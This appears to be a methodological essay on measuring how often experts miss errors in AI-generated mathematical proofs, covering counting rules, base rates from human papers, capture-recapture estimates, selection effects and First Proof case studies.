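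An expert's acceptance may also cover only part of a proof. Referees for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were reportedly 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computer calculations. If formalization had later exposed a mistake in the unchecked calculations, it would have been unfair to say that the referees had missed it. Similarly, two reviewers of the eighth chapter of OpenAI's August results found no confirmed error, but Sienicki and Sienicki report that one recommended minor revision while the other wanted major revision because some analytic passages were too compressed to check fully. The second reviewer therefore hadn't accepted those passages.

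The third condition prevents readers from being counted as missing a problem they noticed. For example, the reports on the tenth chapter mention that a lemma describes an optimization as "direct" without showing the steps. A formalizer who later gets stuck on that optimization has found a gap that readers already knew about.

Sienicki and Sienicki also recall an attempt from an earlier OpenAI exercise, First Proof, that at first seemed likely to be correct. Criticism from experts and the wider community led to a reassessment. Because other people caught the problem by reading, the case is poor evidence that experts in general can't find such errors.

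The August results pose another problem because they came with Lean code from the start. Readers who know that Lean has accepted a theorem may read its prose proof less suspiciously. The indicator excludes these cases because the formalization came first.

One AI proof from 2026 comes close to meeting the conditions for inclusion. On May 20, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard notes that mathematicians with early access had checked the argument and said publicly that they believed it. Five of them (Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin) posted their own shorter version the same day. Within a week, Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument, assuming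 one deep theorem from number theory. By June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had used its Sol model to produce a complete formalization in 1.2 million lines of Lean.

So the experts were right about the main claim, but it is less clear whether they missed smaller errors. A Lean proof can differ from the prose proof, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes manuscript, and Buzzard's post doesn't compare the two in this case. The five mathematicians may also have corrected errors while writing their version. To use this case, someone would have to identify which text the experts accepted and compare it with the Lean code.

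### Four counting rules

The narrowest rule counts only false main claims. These cases are hard to dispute because anyone can check the counterexample, and nobody has to judge how large a repair is. But false main claims are rare and can take a long time to surface. The false stability test for two Higgs doublets stood for about twenty years. The rule also leaves out unresolved main claims, since nobody has refuted them, even when experts plainly accepted a proof that doesn't work. The indicator could therefore stay at zero for years while readers kept missing false steps.

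Under a wider rule, false intermediate claims also count, and unresolved main claims should too. The argument for this rule is that a reader checking a step often has no independent way of knowing whether the theorem is true. A false step looks the same to that reader either way, and accepting it is the same mistake even if the theorem happens to be true.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide how bad a false step must be. Few people would say that experts had failed because they overlooked a misprinted index, but many would if the repair needed a new theorem. Cases like the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo corollary, where the authors changed a 2 to a 3 and then had to revise five results, fall in between. Setting a minimum size of repair would make a measure of oversight depend again on harm, and a reversed sign can be very hard to see but very easy to fix. A better test is whether the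 argument used the false claim as printed. A false formula is a misprint if the next line relies on the correct one, but if the next line relies on the false one, readers missed the error both where it was stated and where it was used.

A single false main claim may still be stronger evidence that experts are missing errors than a single flawed proof of a true theorem. Referees often ask whether a result is plausible before they look at the details, and a true theorem passes that test however bad its proof is. An expert who accepts a false theorem has missed the problem both when judging its plausibility and when checking its proof.

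A third rule also counts missing hypotheses and edge cases, which provides more cases, so a change would show up sooner. Boundary cases are also a sensible test of readers, because checking them takes care rather than brilliance. But these slips are common in the best human papers, including 7 of the 50 in AnnalsChallenge. Experts also knowingly read past such omissions. For example, a reader who has always taken ℓ to be at least 2 hasn't missed anything when a paper omits that condition.

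There are two ways to make this rule fairer. The readers can list the conditions they supplied themselves, so that a later count excludes them. The count can also include only omissions that damage a later step. For example, Tao's estimate for n numbers broke down at n = 3, and a reader who had silently excluded that case would have found that the rest of the proof needed it.

The last rule counts everything and gives each class a weight, so it throws away no data and doesn't treat a false theorem and a forgotten zero as equals. But nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. An invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose experts accept 100 AI proofs and 100 human proofs, and formalizers then record the worst defect the experts hadn't pointed out in each proof.

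| Worst defect | AI proofs | Human proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 48 |
| Routine gap | 40 | 30 |
| Missing hypothesis or edge case | 10 | 16 |
| False intermediate claim | 6 | 4 |
| False main claim | 1 | 2 |

Whether the human or the AI proofs look worse depends on which classes of error are counted. If only false main claims are counted, the human proofs look worse, by 2 to 1. Adding false intermediate claims makes the AI proofs look worse, by 7 to 6. Adding missing hypotheses as well makes the human proofs look worse again, by 22 to 17, and adding routine gaps makes the AI proofs look worse again, by 57 to 52.

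Weighting the defects by severity doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the weights. If the four classes get 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, from mildest to most serious, both groups score 82. With 1, 3, 10 and 30 points, the AI proofs score 160 and the human proofs 178. With 1 point for each of the two milder classes and 5 for each of the two more serious ones, the AI proofs score 85 and the human proofs 76. Someone who had seen the data could choose weights to support either conclusion.

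The best rule for judging whether experts are missing errors is to count every false step, whether or not the theorem is still true. This includes the errors that a reader checking for correctness should catch and excludes most of the flaws that readers knowingly forgive. Reports should include false main claims in the total but also show them separately, because some people will accept only those as evidence. Missing hypotheses should have their own column.

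### Routine gaps and readability

A routine gap is not an error, so a reader who passes over one has usually done nothing wrong. A rise in routine gaps might still matter as a sign that proofs are getting harder to read. A reader who has ten hours for a proof and spends eight of them filling gaps has only two left to look for errors.

There is some reason to expect this with AI proofs. Tao (2025), contrasting human proofs with machine-generated ones, wrote on the Lean community's chat that the human search for a proof, including the failed attempts, also influences how people write it up, such as the order of the argument and the choice of notation. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard observed that the deepest AI proofs so far had typically come with a poorly written PDF or none. They might have a complete Lean formalization, but that gives little indication of where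 the new ideas are.

The number of gaps is an unreliable measure of readability, though. It can rise because formalizers have started to keep better records, or because a company has asked its model for shorter papers. It also depends on the tools, as the work on Euclid showed. And a proof can be unreadable even if it has no gaps. The unit distance argument is harder to learn from 1.2 million lines of Lean than from the short version by the five mathematicians.

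More direct measures would be how many hours readers need per page and how often they have to ask for an explanation. If both rise along with the number of routine gaps, and the formalizers haven't changed their methods, the proofs are probably getting harder to read. That would be a reason to expect more missed errors in future, but it wouldn't show that experts had already missed any.

### How often readers miss errors in human proofs

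The best-known figures on errors in human papers come from reviews by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who read papers unusually carefully when he reviewed them for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 of these reviews and judged that 17 reported an error. He meant to count only serious errors, not typos or mistakes that are easy to correct (Lamport 2022, *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*).

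Eight of the 17 reviews reported incorrect results. The other nine presumably concerned proofs whose conclusions Bergman hadn't shown to be false. The choice of rule therefore makes a large difference here too, since counting every error gives 33% and counting only incorrect results gives 16%. The share of papers with a false main claim could be lower still, because an incorrect result need not be a paper's main theorem.

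In a few talks over about ten years, Lamport said that a third of published, refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologized and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

Bergman eventually wrote 84 reviews, of which 28 reported errors and 11 reported incorrect results. The share with errors stayed at a third, while the share with incorrect results fell to 13%. These shares are not a precise baseline. Two of the eight incorrect results in the original group were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Two of the group's papers without errors were written only to correct mistakes he had reported earlier, and excluding those two papers would make the share with errors 17 in 49, or 35%.

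Lamport takes some comfort from having reached the same total twice, about 25 years apart. But the second time, he couldn't decide whether one mistake was serious, and to match his earlier count he classified it as not an error. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. His definition also distinguishes errors from typos by what the author believed, and an AI-written proof may have no author to ask.

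More recently, Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 60, that is 8% to 17% of the papers.

One of the five was his own paper from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of certain maps, but the theorem still seemed to hold once the description was corrected. He had wondered about that calculation for some time, and his co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months before. This is probably a case of a false step in the proof of a true theorem. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to stated theorems, although he doesn't say whether adding an obvious condition would have made those theorems true.

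Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed, so his figure is a minimum. Bergman's is too, since even a careful reader can overlook mistakes. Each sample consists of papers that one person happened to read. Neither man recorded how thoroughly the original referees had checked the papers, so some of the errors may have got through because nobody looked for them.

Given these figures, a single percentage isn't alarming in itself. If formalizers found false steps in 20% of the AI proofs that experts had passed, that rate would be below Bergman's figure and above Castillo-Ramirez's. It might still be too high for someone who wants to rely on the proofs. But the claim that experts can *no longer* catch errors is about a change, so it requires a comparison with human proofs.

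The human proofs need to be about as long as the AI proofs. Suppose each page has an independent 1% chance of containing a false step that readers miss. The chance of at least one such step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in a 10-page proof and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a 100-page proof. If the AI proofs are long and the human proofs are short, the AI proofs will look much worse even though readers check both equally well.

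The field matters because customs differ, and a paper in analysis may omit conditions that a paper in algebra would state. A short calculation is also easier to check than an argument that depends on dozens of earlier papers. Lamport knew of no reason to expect very different numbers outside ring theory, Bergman's speciality, but he had no data from other fields.

Studies should also use the same method to find defects in both groups. Bergman found his by reading, and Lean would probably have found more, so comparing a Lean count for AI proofs with Bergman's third would make experts look worse at checking AI proofs. Ideally, readers would have the same amount of time for both kinds of proof and wouldn't know which kind they were reading.

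### The error that Buzzard missed

The clearest reported case of formalization exposing an error that an expert had missed is a small one. In the summer of 2026, Buzzard wanted the theory of finite flat group schemes (algebraic objects used in number theory) in Lean for his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave some classic papers to two AI systems, Fable and ChatGPT, and had them write up the theory in ordinary prose. The day before a workshop in July, he passed the PDF to Logos, whose formalization tool he wanted to try.

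On the first day of the workshop, the people from Logos told Buzzard that one of the claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample. He checked and agreed. The AI systems had misdescribed a standard construction, so the theory itself was fine. He corrected the PDF and later wrote on Xena, "I had missed this myself though when reading through the pdf."

An AI wrote the text, a named expert, Buzzard, read it, and the error was found afterwards. It is more doubtful that he read it *for correctness* and accepted it. He is well qualified to judge the text, and saying that he "missed" the error suggests that he might have caught it. But he describes only reading through the PDF. He didn't vouch for it publicly, and he had little reason to work through each step because he was about to have them all formalized. Readers also tend to be less careful when an argument looks familiar,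 as Voevodsky warned in the remark Bernstein quotes, and an account of a standard construction looks very familiar.

Buzzard probably did read the passage, but without checking it fully. The case belongs in a list of incidents, and shouldn't go into the indicator unless he says he read the passage for correctness and believed it.

If he did say so, whether the case counts would depend on the rule. The rule that counts only false main claims would exclude it, because an exposition of known theory has no new headline theorem. The rule that counts false steps would include it unless a plainly intended condition makes the claim true. Buzzard's post doesn't give the claim or the counterexample, so a missing hypothesis remains possible. The rule that also counts missing hypotheses would include the case either way, and a weighted score would give it a weight between the lowest and the highest.

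Even a clear miss would be a single case. Buzzard presumably reads many AI-written passages and doesn't write blog posts about the ones that turn out to be correct.

### Experts with too little time to read

Experts who are as good as ever at finding errors may still miss more of them, because they have less time for each proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that this is already happening. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it in their own work. That process depends on human attention, which is limited. In their view, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts made arguments effortless to produce but no easier to check, so mathematicians will inevitably fall behind.

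DeMillo and Lipton understate the computing cost. Kallel and El Louadi put it at less than $2,000 per problem for the August results, which is cheap but not zero. DeMillo and Lipton also give a reason to expect trouble, but no figures on how many hours mathematicians have spent reading AI proofs or how many errors they have missed.

Kallel and El Louadi make a similar argument in a form that is easier to apply. If a field has H expert hours available per month and a competent check takes a hours, experts can check at most H/a claims per month. They were discussing checks that a Lean statement matches the informal one, but the same arithmetic applies to reading proofs. Suppose a field has 200 expert hours a month and a proper reading takes 20. If 100 proofs arrive that month, experts can read 10 properly and ignore the other 90, or spend two hours on each of the 100.

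Two-hour readings would let more errors through, so the indicator would rise even though the experts were as capable as before. If experts instead read only 10 proofs, the indicator could stay low because it would not cover the other 90. To interpret it, readers therefore also need to know what share of AI proofs experts read and how long they spent on each.

Kallel and El Louadi's main example is OpenAI's claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups and the algebras built from them. The Lean statement is only 223 lines long. Four weeks after its release, people were still arguing about whether the groups in it had a property that the conjecture requires, and Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read the statement and given a verdict. Sienicki and Sienicki list one favourable assessment of the chapter on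 the counterexample, but it is not clear whether the assessor was the kind of specialist Kallel and El Louadi had in mind.

DeMillo and Lipton also object to how companies recruit readers. Experts were reportedly screening some of OpenAI's manuscripts, and DeMillo and Lipton call it a flagrant breach of peer-review norms to use hand-picked reviewers who know where a paper came from and what verdict to expect. Such reviewers may well be less suspicious, but the mathematicians who vouched for the unit distance proof also had early access to it, and they were right about the main claim. It seems better to record who chose the readers than to exclude all these cases.

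Their alternative is for a company to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to defend the result before an audience. This would take little of the audience's time and might expose a weak argument. But the proof wouldn't count as expert-passed, because nobody in the audience would have read it, and the society accepts all reasonable abstracts without certifying that they're correct.

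Some experts now refuse to read AI-written prose to save their attention. The day after the July workshop, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page PDF in which Sol gave a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had one, 1,076 lines long, and he confirmed what it proved in less than five minutes. This was a sensible use of his time, but the PDF never became an expert-passed proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts didn't even have a full prose proof to accept or reject, because Levent Alpöge released the proof in November as Lean code with a four-page note. If this becomes the normal way to publish, the indicator will cover a shrinking share of AI mathematics and may leave out the hardest proofs.

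## Turning classified defects into a rate

Once people have agreed which classes of defect count, the indicator is the number of proofs with a defect in one of those classes divided by the number of expert-passed AI proofs that someone has formalized. Deciding which proofs belong in the numerator and denominator is harder than doing the calculation.

### Four rates from one set of proofs

Nobody appears to have published such a count for real proofs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose experts accept 100 AI proofs and formalizers later finish all of them. If each proof is classed by its worst defect, 60 have a routine gap, 14 have a missing hypothesis or edge case, 4 have a false intermediate claim, 1 has a false main claim, and 21 have no defects.

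| Defects that count | Indicator | If two borderline cases move up a class | New indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False main claims only | 1% | Two false lemmas turn out to be headline results | 3% |
| All false claims | 5% | Two authors turn out not to have intended the missing condition | 7% |
| False claims and missing hypotheses | 19% | Two routine gaps turn out to need an extra condition | 21% |
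| Any defect | 79% | Two clean proofs turn out to have a routine gap | 81% |

Each move changes only the figure in its own row. For example, reclassifying two missing hypotheses as false claims doesn't change the 19%, because that figure already includes both classes. The same two cases triple the lowest rate and raise the next by 40%, because the counts there are small, but they hardly affect the highest.

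The 5% figure counts every false step, so it depends on deciding whether the authors intended a condition they left out, which is one of the hardest judgements. The theorem on super-Pareto variables could be classified either way. A report should give all four figures and say how many disputed cases lie on each boundary.

Chance also adds uncertainty, even if nobody disputes a label. Finding 5 defective proofs in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. If the true rates were 5% for human proofs and 10% for AI proofs, a study would need about 430 proofs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

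### Errors that experts caught

A low indicator can mean that experts catch nearly all errors or that the proofs they read contain few. Suppose experts notice half of all false steps, and 10 of the 100 proofs they read contain one. They reject 5 proofs and pass 95, and formalizers then find a false step in 5 of the 95, or about 5%. Now suppose the AI system's own checks remove 8 of the 10 errors before the experts read the proofs. The experts reject one proof and pass 99, one of which contains a false step, so the indicator falls to about 1% even though they still notice only half of all false steps.

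Computing the rate at which experts miss errors therefore requires counting the errors they caught as well. This means formalizing all the proofs they read, including those they rejected, in the versions they read. If formalization finds 20 countable defects and the experts had already reported 9 of them, they caught 45%. With only 20 defects, the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method runs from roughly 26% to 66%.

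Few people will want to formalize a proof that experts have already rejected. But leaving these proofs out removes most of the errors that experts caught, which makes experts look much worse at catching errors than they are. Formalizing a corrected version has the same effect.

Formalization misses errors too. Suppose the experts reported 12 defects in all, the 9 above and 3 that formalization didn't find. The two lists then contain 12 + 20 − 9 = 23 different defects. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they never caught, and it works here as well. Formalization found 9 of the experts' 12 defects, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the defects, the total is

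(12 × 20)/9 ≈ 27,

which leaves about four that neither method found.

This estimate assumes that errors experts notice are no more likely than others to turn up in formalization. That is rarely true, because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each method finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each list then has 20 errors, and about 16.4 of them appear on both. The estimated total is (20 × 20)/16.4, or about 24, instead of 40. The estimate is too low because both lists contain mostly the same obvious errors, which makes them look nearly complete.

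Some errors can escape both methods for the same reason. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on unpublished problems in which some AI solutions cited papers that don't contain the claimed results. A reader may trust such a citation, and a formalizer may assume the cited result as a named hypothesis. A prover may also silently repair a slip that a reader corrects without noticing. When both methods miss the same errors, the estimated total is too low and the experts' 45% is too high.

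The estimate can also be too high. If experts mostly notice bad citations while formalizers mostly notice boundary cases, their lists will overlap very little, however many defects there are.

### When formalization finds nothing

If formalizers find no countable defect in n proofs, the true rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Finding none in 150 proofs therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/150, or 2%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 proofs without a countable defect.

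The bound covers only errors that formalization would reveal. It also assumes that errors occur independently, and they may not. One sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, so 150 manuscripts that share a few constructions provide less evidence than 150 unrelated ones.

### OpenAI's First Proof submissions

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. On February 5, 2026, its 11 founders posted ten lemmas from their own work. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten on February 14, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six the same day, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

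Six days later, OpenAI no longer considered its attempt at problem 2 probably correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to the official First Proof commentary and further community analysis, and still lists the attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as probably correct.

One failure in six is 17%, with an interval from 3% to 56%, but this is not a value of the indicator. People found the error by reading, and nobody appears to have published a Lean formalization of any of the ten attempts. OpenAI also doesn't name the experts whose feedback it relied on. For some attempts, it had the model expand or clarify parts of the proof after that feedback, so it is unclear which text the experts approved. Under the conditions for an expert-passed proof, the six attempts count in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

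The five remaining attempts have a mixed record. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, treats 4 and 6 as correct because expert discussion reached a consensus on them. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, compared OpenAI's ten attempts with those of their own system, which did better. At least three mathematicians graded each attempt without knowing which system had written it. They unanimously judged three of OpenAI's attempts correct and three incorrect, and did not all agree on the other four. At least two of the five that OpenAI still considered probably correct therefore failed to convince every grader. A definition of "expert-passed" therefore has to specify whether one doubtful reader is enough to exclude a proof.

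Sun also reports a borderline case in proofs of problem 10 by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. Experts had certified two versions of the proof as sound, but Sun's AI checker rejected the argument because it inverts the diagonal entries of the problem's matrices, which may be zero. Specialists take for granted that those entries are positive. A formalizer would meet the same obstacle and would have to record either a missing hypothesis or no defect.

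### Later rounds of First Proof

The project's organizers didn't grade that first round, but they have graded both rounds since. Thirty expert referees assessed 39 solutions by four AI systems in June 2026, with two or three referees per solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to call an error or gap minor only if they trusted a competent mathematician to fix it fully without their checking the correction.

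Passed solutions can therefore contain errors that the referees knew about, and the indicator has to leave these out. For example, one referee of submission 1A noted that a passage describing the proof's strategy was misleading and perhaps false. The proof never uses the passage, so it wouldn't count as a false step even if every referee had missed it.

The pass mark was also hard to apply. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers fell on the threshold, and that the graders met for two days to do work that can take six months or more for a typical proof. Another panel might have passed a different number. First Proof (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with seven correct answers in October, two more than OpenAI's previous entry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. This implies that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had five correct answers in June, but the panel that Zhao and colleagues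 assembled passed only three.

The October round tested five systems on ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports scores of 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0, so experts passed 23 AI proofs. These proofs would make a good sample to formalize because the organizers know who read each one, the texts are fixed, and the referee reports are public. The rejected solutions could supply the errors that experts caught.

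The 23 proofs would be a small sample, though. Even if formalizers found no false step in any of them, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 13% on the share of proofs with a false step. The proofs also aren't independent, since several systems solved the same problems and three of the five systems used GPT-6 Astra.

### Proofs that never reach the count

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announcements of problems solved by AI as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies seldom say how many problems the AI attempted. Their remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance and report every result. Formalizers could do the same with a list of proofs. Otherwise, the proofs they finish will differ from the rest in several ways.

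**People formalize easy fields first.** Browning and colleagues chose theorems from the *Annals* to state in Lean, covering 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics and none of the 16 on Lie groups and other topological groups. Such uneven coverage can change a rate considerably. Suppose experts have passed equal numbers of AI proofs in two fields, and the 100 formalized proofs in the invented example consist of 80 from the easy field and 20 from the hard one. If 2 of the 80 and 3 of the 20 contain false claims, the overall rate is 5%. The rates within the fields are 2.5% and 15%, and weighting them equally, to match the numbers of passed proofs, gives almost 9%. This correction is impossible for a field in which nobody has formalized anything, and anyone reporting the rate should say that it doesn't cover that field.

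**Abandoned formalizations may hide the worst errors**, because a false theorem has no valid proof to formalize. Suppose formalizers in the same example had started 120 proofs and abandoned 20. If none of the 20 contains a false claim, the rate is 5/120, or about 4%. If all of them do, it is 25/120, or about 21%. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, because a formalization can also stop for lack of money or library definitions. The ten *Annals* theorems that still had no accepted Lean proof in early October therefore aren't suspect for that reason alone. Only a record of why each formalization stopped can narrow the range.

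People sometimes leave out bad proofs for good reasons. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses First Proof's June solutions to test AI proof checkers, but discards all the solutions from one of the four systems because they contained so many errors. Doing the same would distort a measurement of how many errors experts catch.

**Recent proofs have had less time to be formalized.** Their defect rate can therefore look too low, because flawed proofs usually take longer to formalize than sound ones, as someone has to work out what went wrong. Suppose formalizers start on 100 proofs in January, and the 90 sound ones take a month each while the 10 flawed ones take six months. The defect rate among finished proofs is 0% in March and 10% in August. When comparing proofs from different years, it is better to wait equally long after the experts' verdict and to use the same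 prover for all of them, since a better prover could make the newer proofs look worse.

Some AI systems formalize proofs before a paper is released. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, wrote the text and formalized nearly all of it in Lean before the author posted the paper. Any false step that Lean exposed was removed before outside experts had a chance to catch or miss it.

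The proofs left to test the experts may be unusual. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of OpenAI's October results have a complete Lean certificate. Many of the others may have been harder to formalize, because Mathlib lacks the definitions or because the argument is wrong. If experts read mostly these, the indicator could rise even as AI proofs overall became more reliable. Selective submission can have the opposite effect. First Proof's October round gave negative scores for wrong answers, and Anthropic's entry withheld half its solutions, so the referees never saw whatever errors those contained.

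### What a public defect record should hold

First Proof already publishes much of what a defect record needs, including the problems, the AI solutions, the referee reports and the systems' logs. Submission 3B from the June round shows what an entry could look like. The problem concerns weights that add up to 1, each kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p. This condition fails for three equal weights and p = 0.4, because at least two weights must be kept to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

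The submission correctly showed that the inequality fails for some weights whenever p is above 1/3, except at p = 1/2 and p = 1. Below 1/3, it relied on a lemma that the referees refuted with a counterexample. The mathematicians who posed the problem think the inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but their proof covers only p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

| Field | Entry for submission 3B |
|---|---|
| Proof and version | Problem 3, submission B, as the referees read it in June 2026 |
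| Author | UCLA Moonshot Harness, running on GPT-5.5 Pro without human help |
| Checks before release | Attempted citation checks; no formalization reported |
| Readers and verdict | Three expert referees, all for rejection |
| Time for reading | A two-day meeting that covered other submissions too |
| Formalization: start, end and reason for stopping | None known |
| Defective step, in its original wording | Lemma 3, a comparison theorem that the submission attributes to the literature |
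| Evidence | An explicit counterexample in the referee reports |
| Who found it, and when | The referees, June 2026 |
| Class, with any disagreement | False lemma; main claim unresolved for p up to 1/3 |
| Repair | None reported |
| Results that depend on it | None reported |

The formalization field matters here even though it is empty. The submission presents Lemma 3 as a known result, so a formalizer might have assumed it. In that case the experts would have caught an error that formalization missed, and the entry would belong only on the experts' list.

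An AI system's log can supply some of the fields. Zhao and colleagues' system records the affected claim, the type of defect, the missing evidence, the repair needed and whether the main result depends on it. But its most serious grade covers both errors that invalidate the conclusion and essential steps that merely lack support, so someone still has to assign the class.

Every proof needs an entry, including those without defects. The best time to create it is when the experts give their verdict, before anyone knows whether the formalization will succeed.
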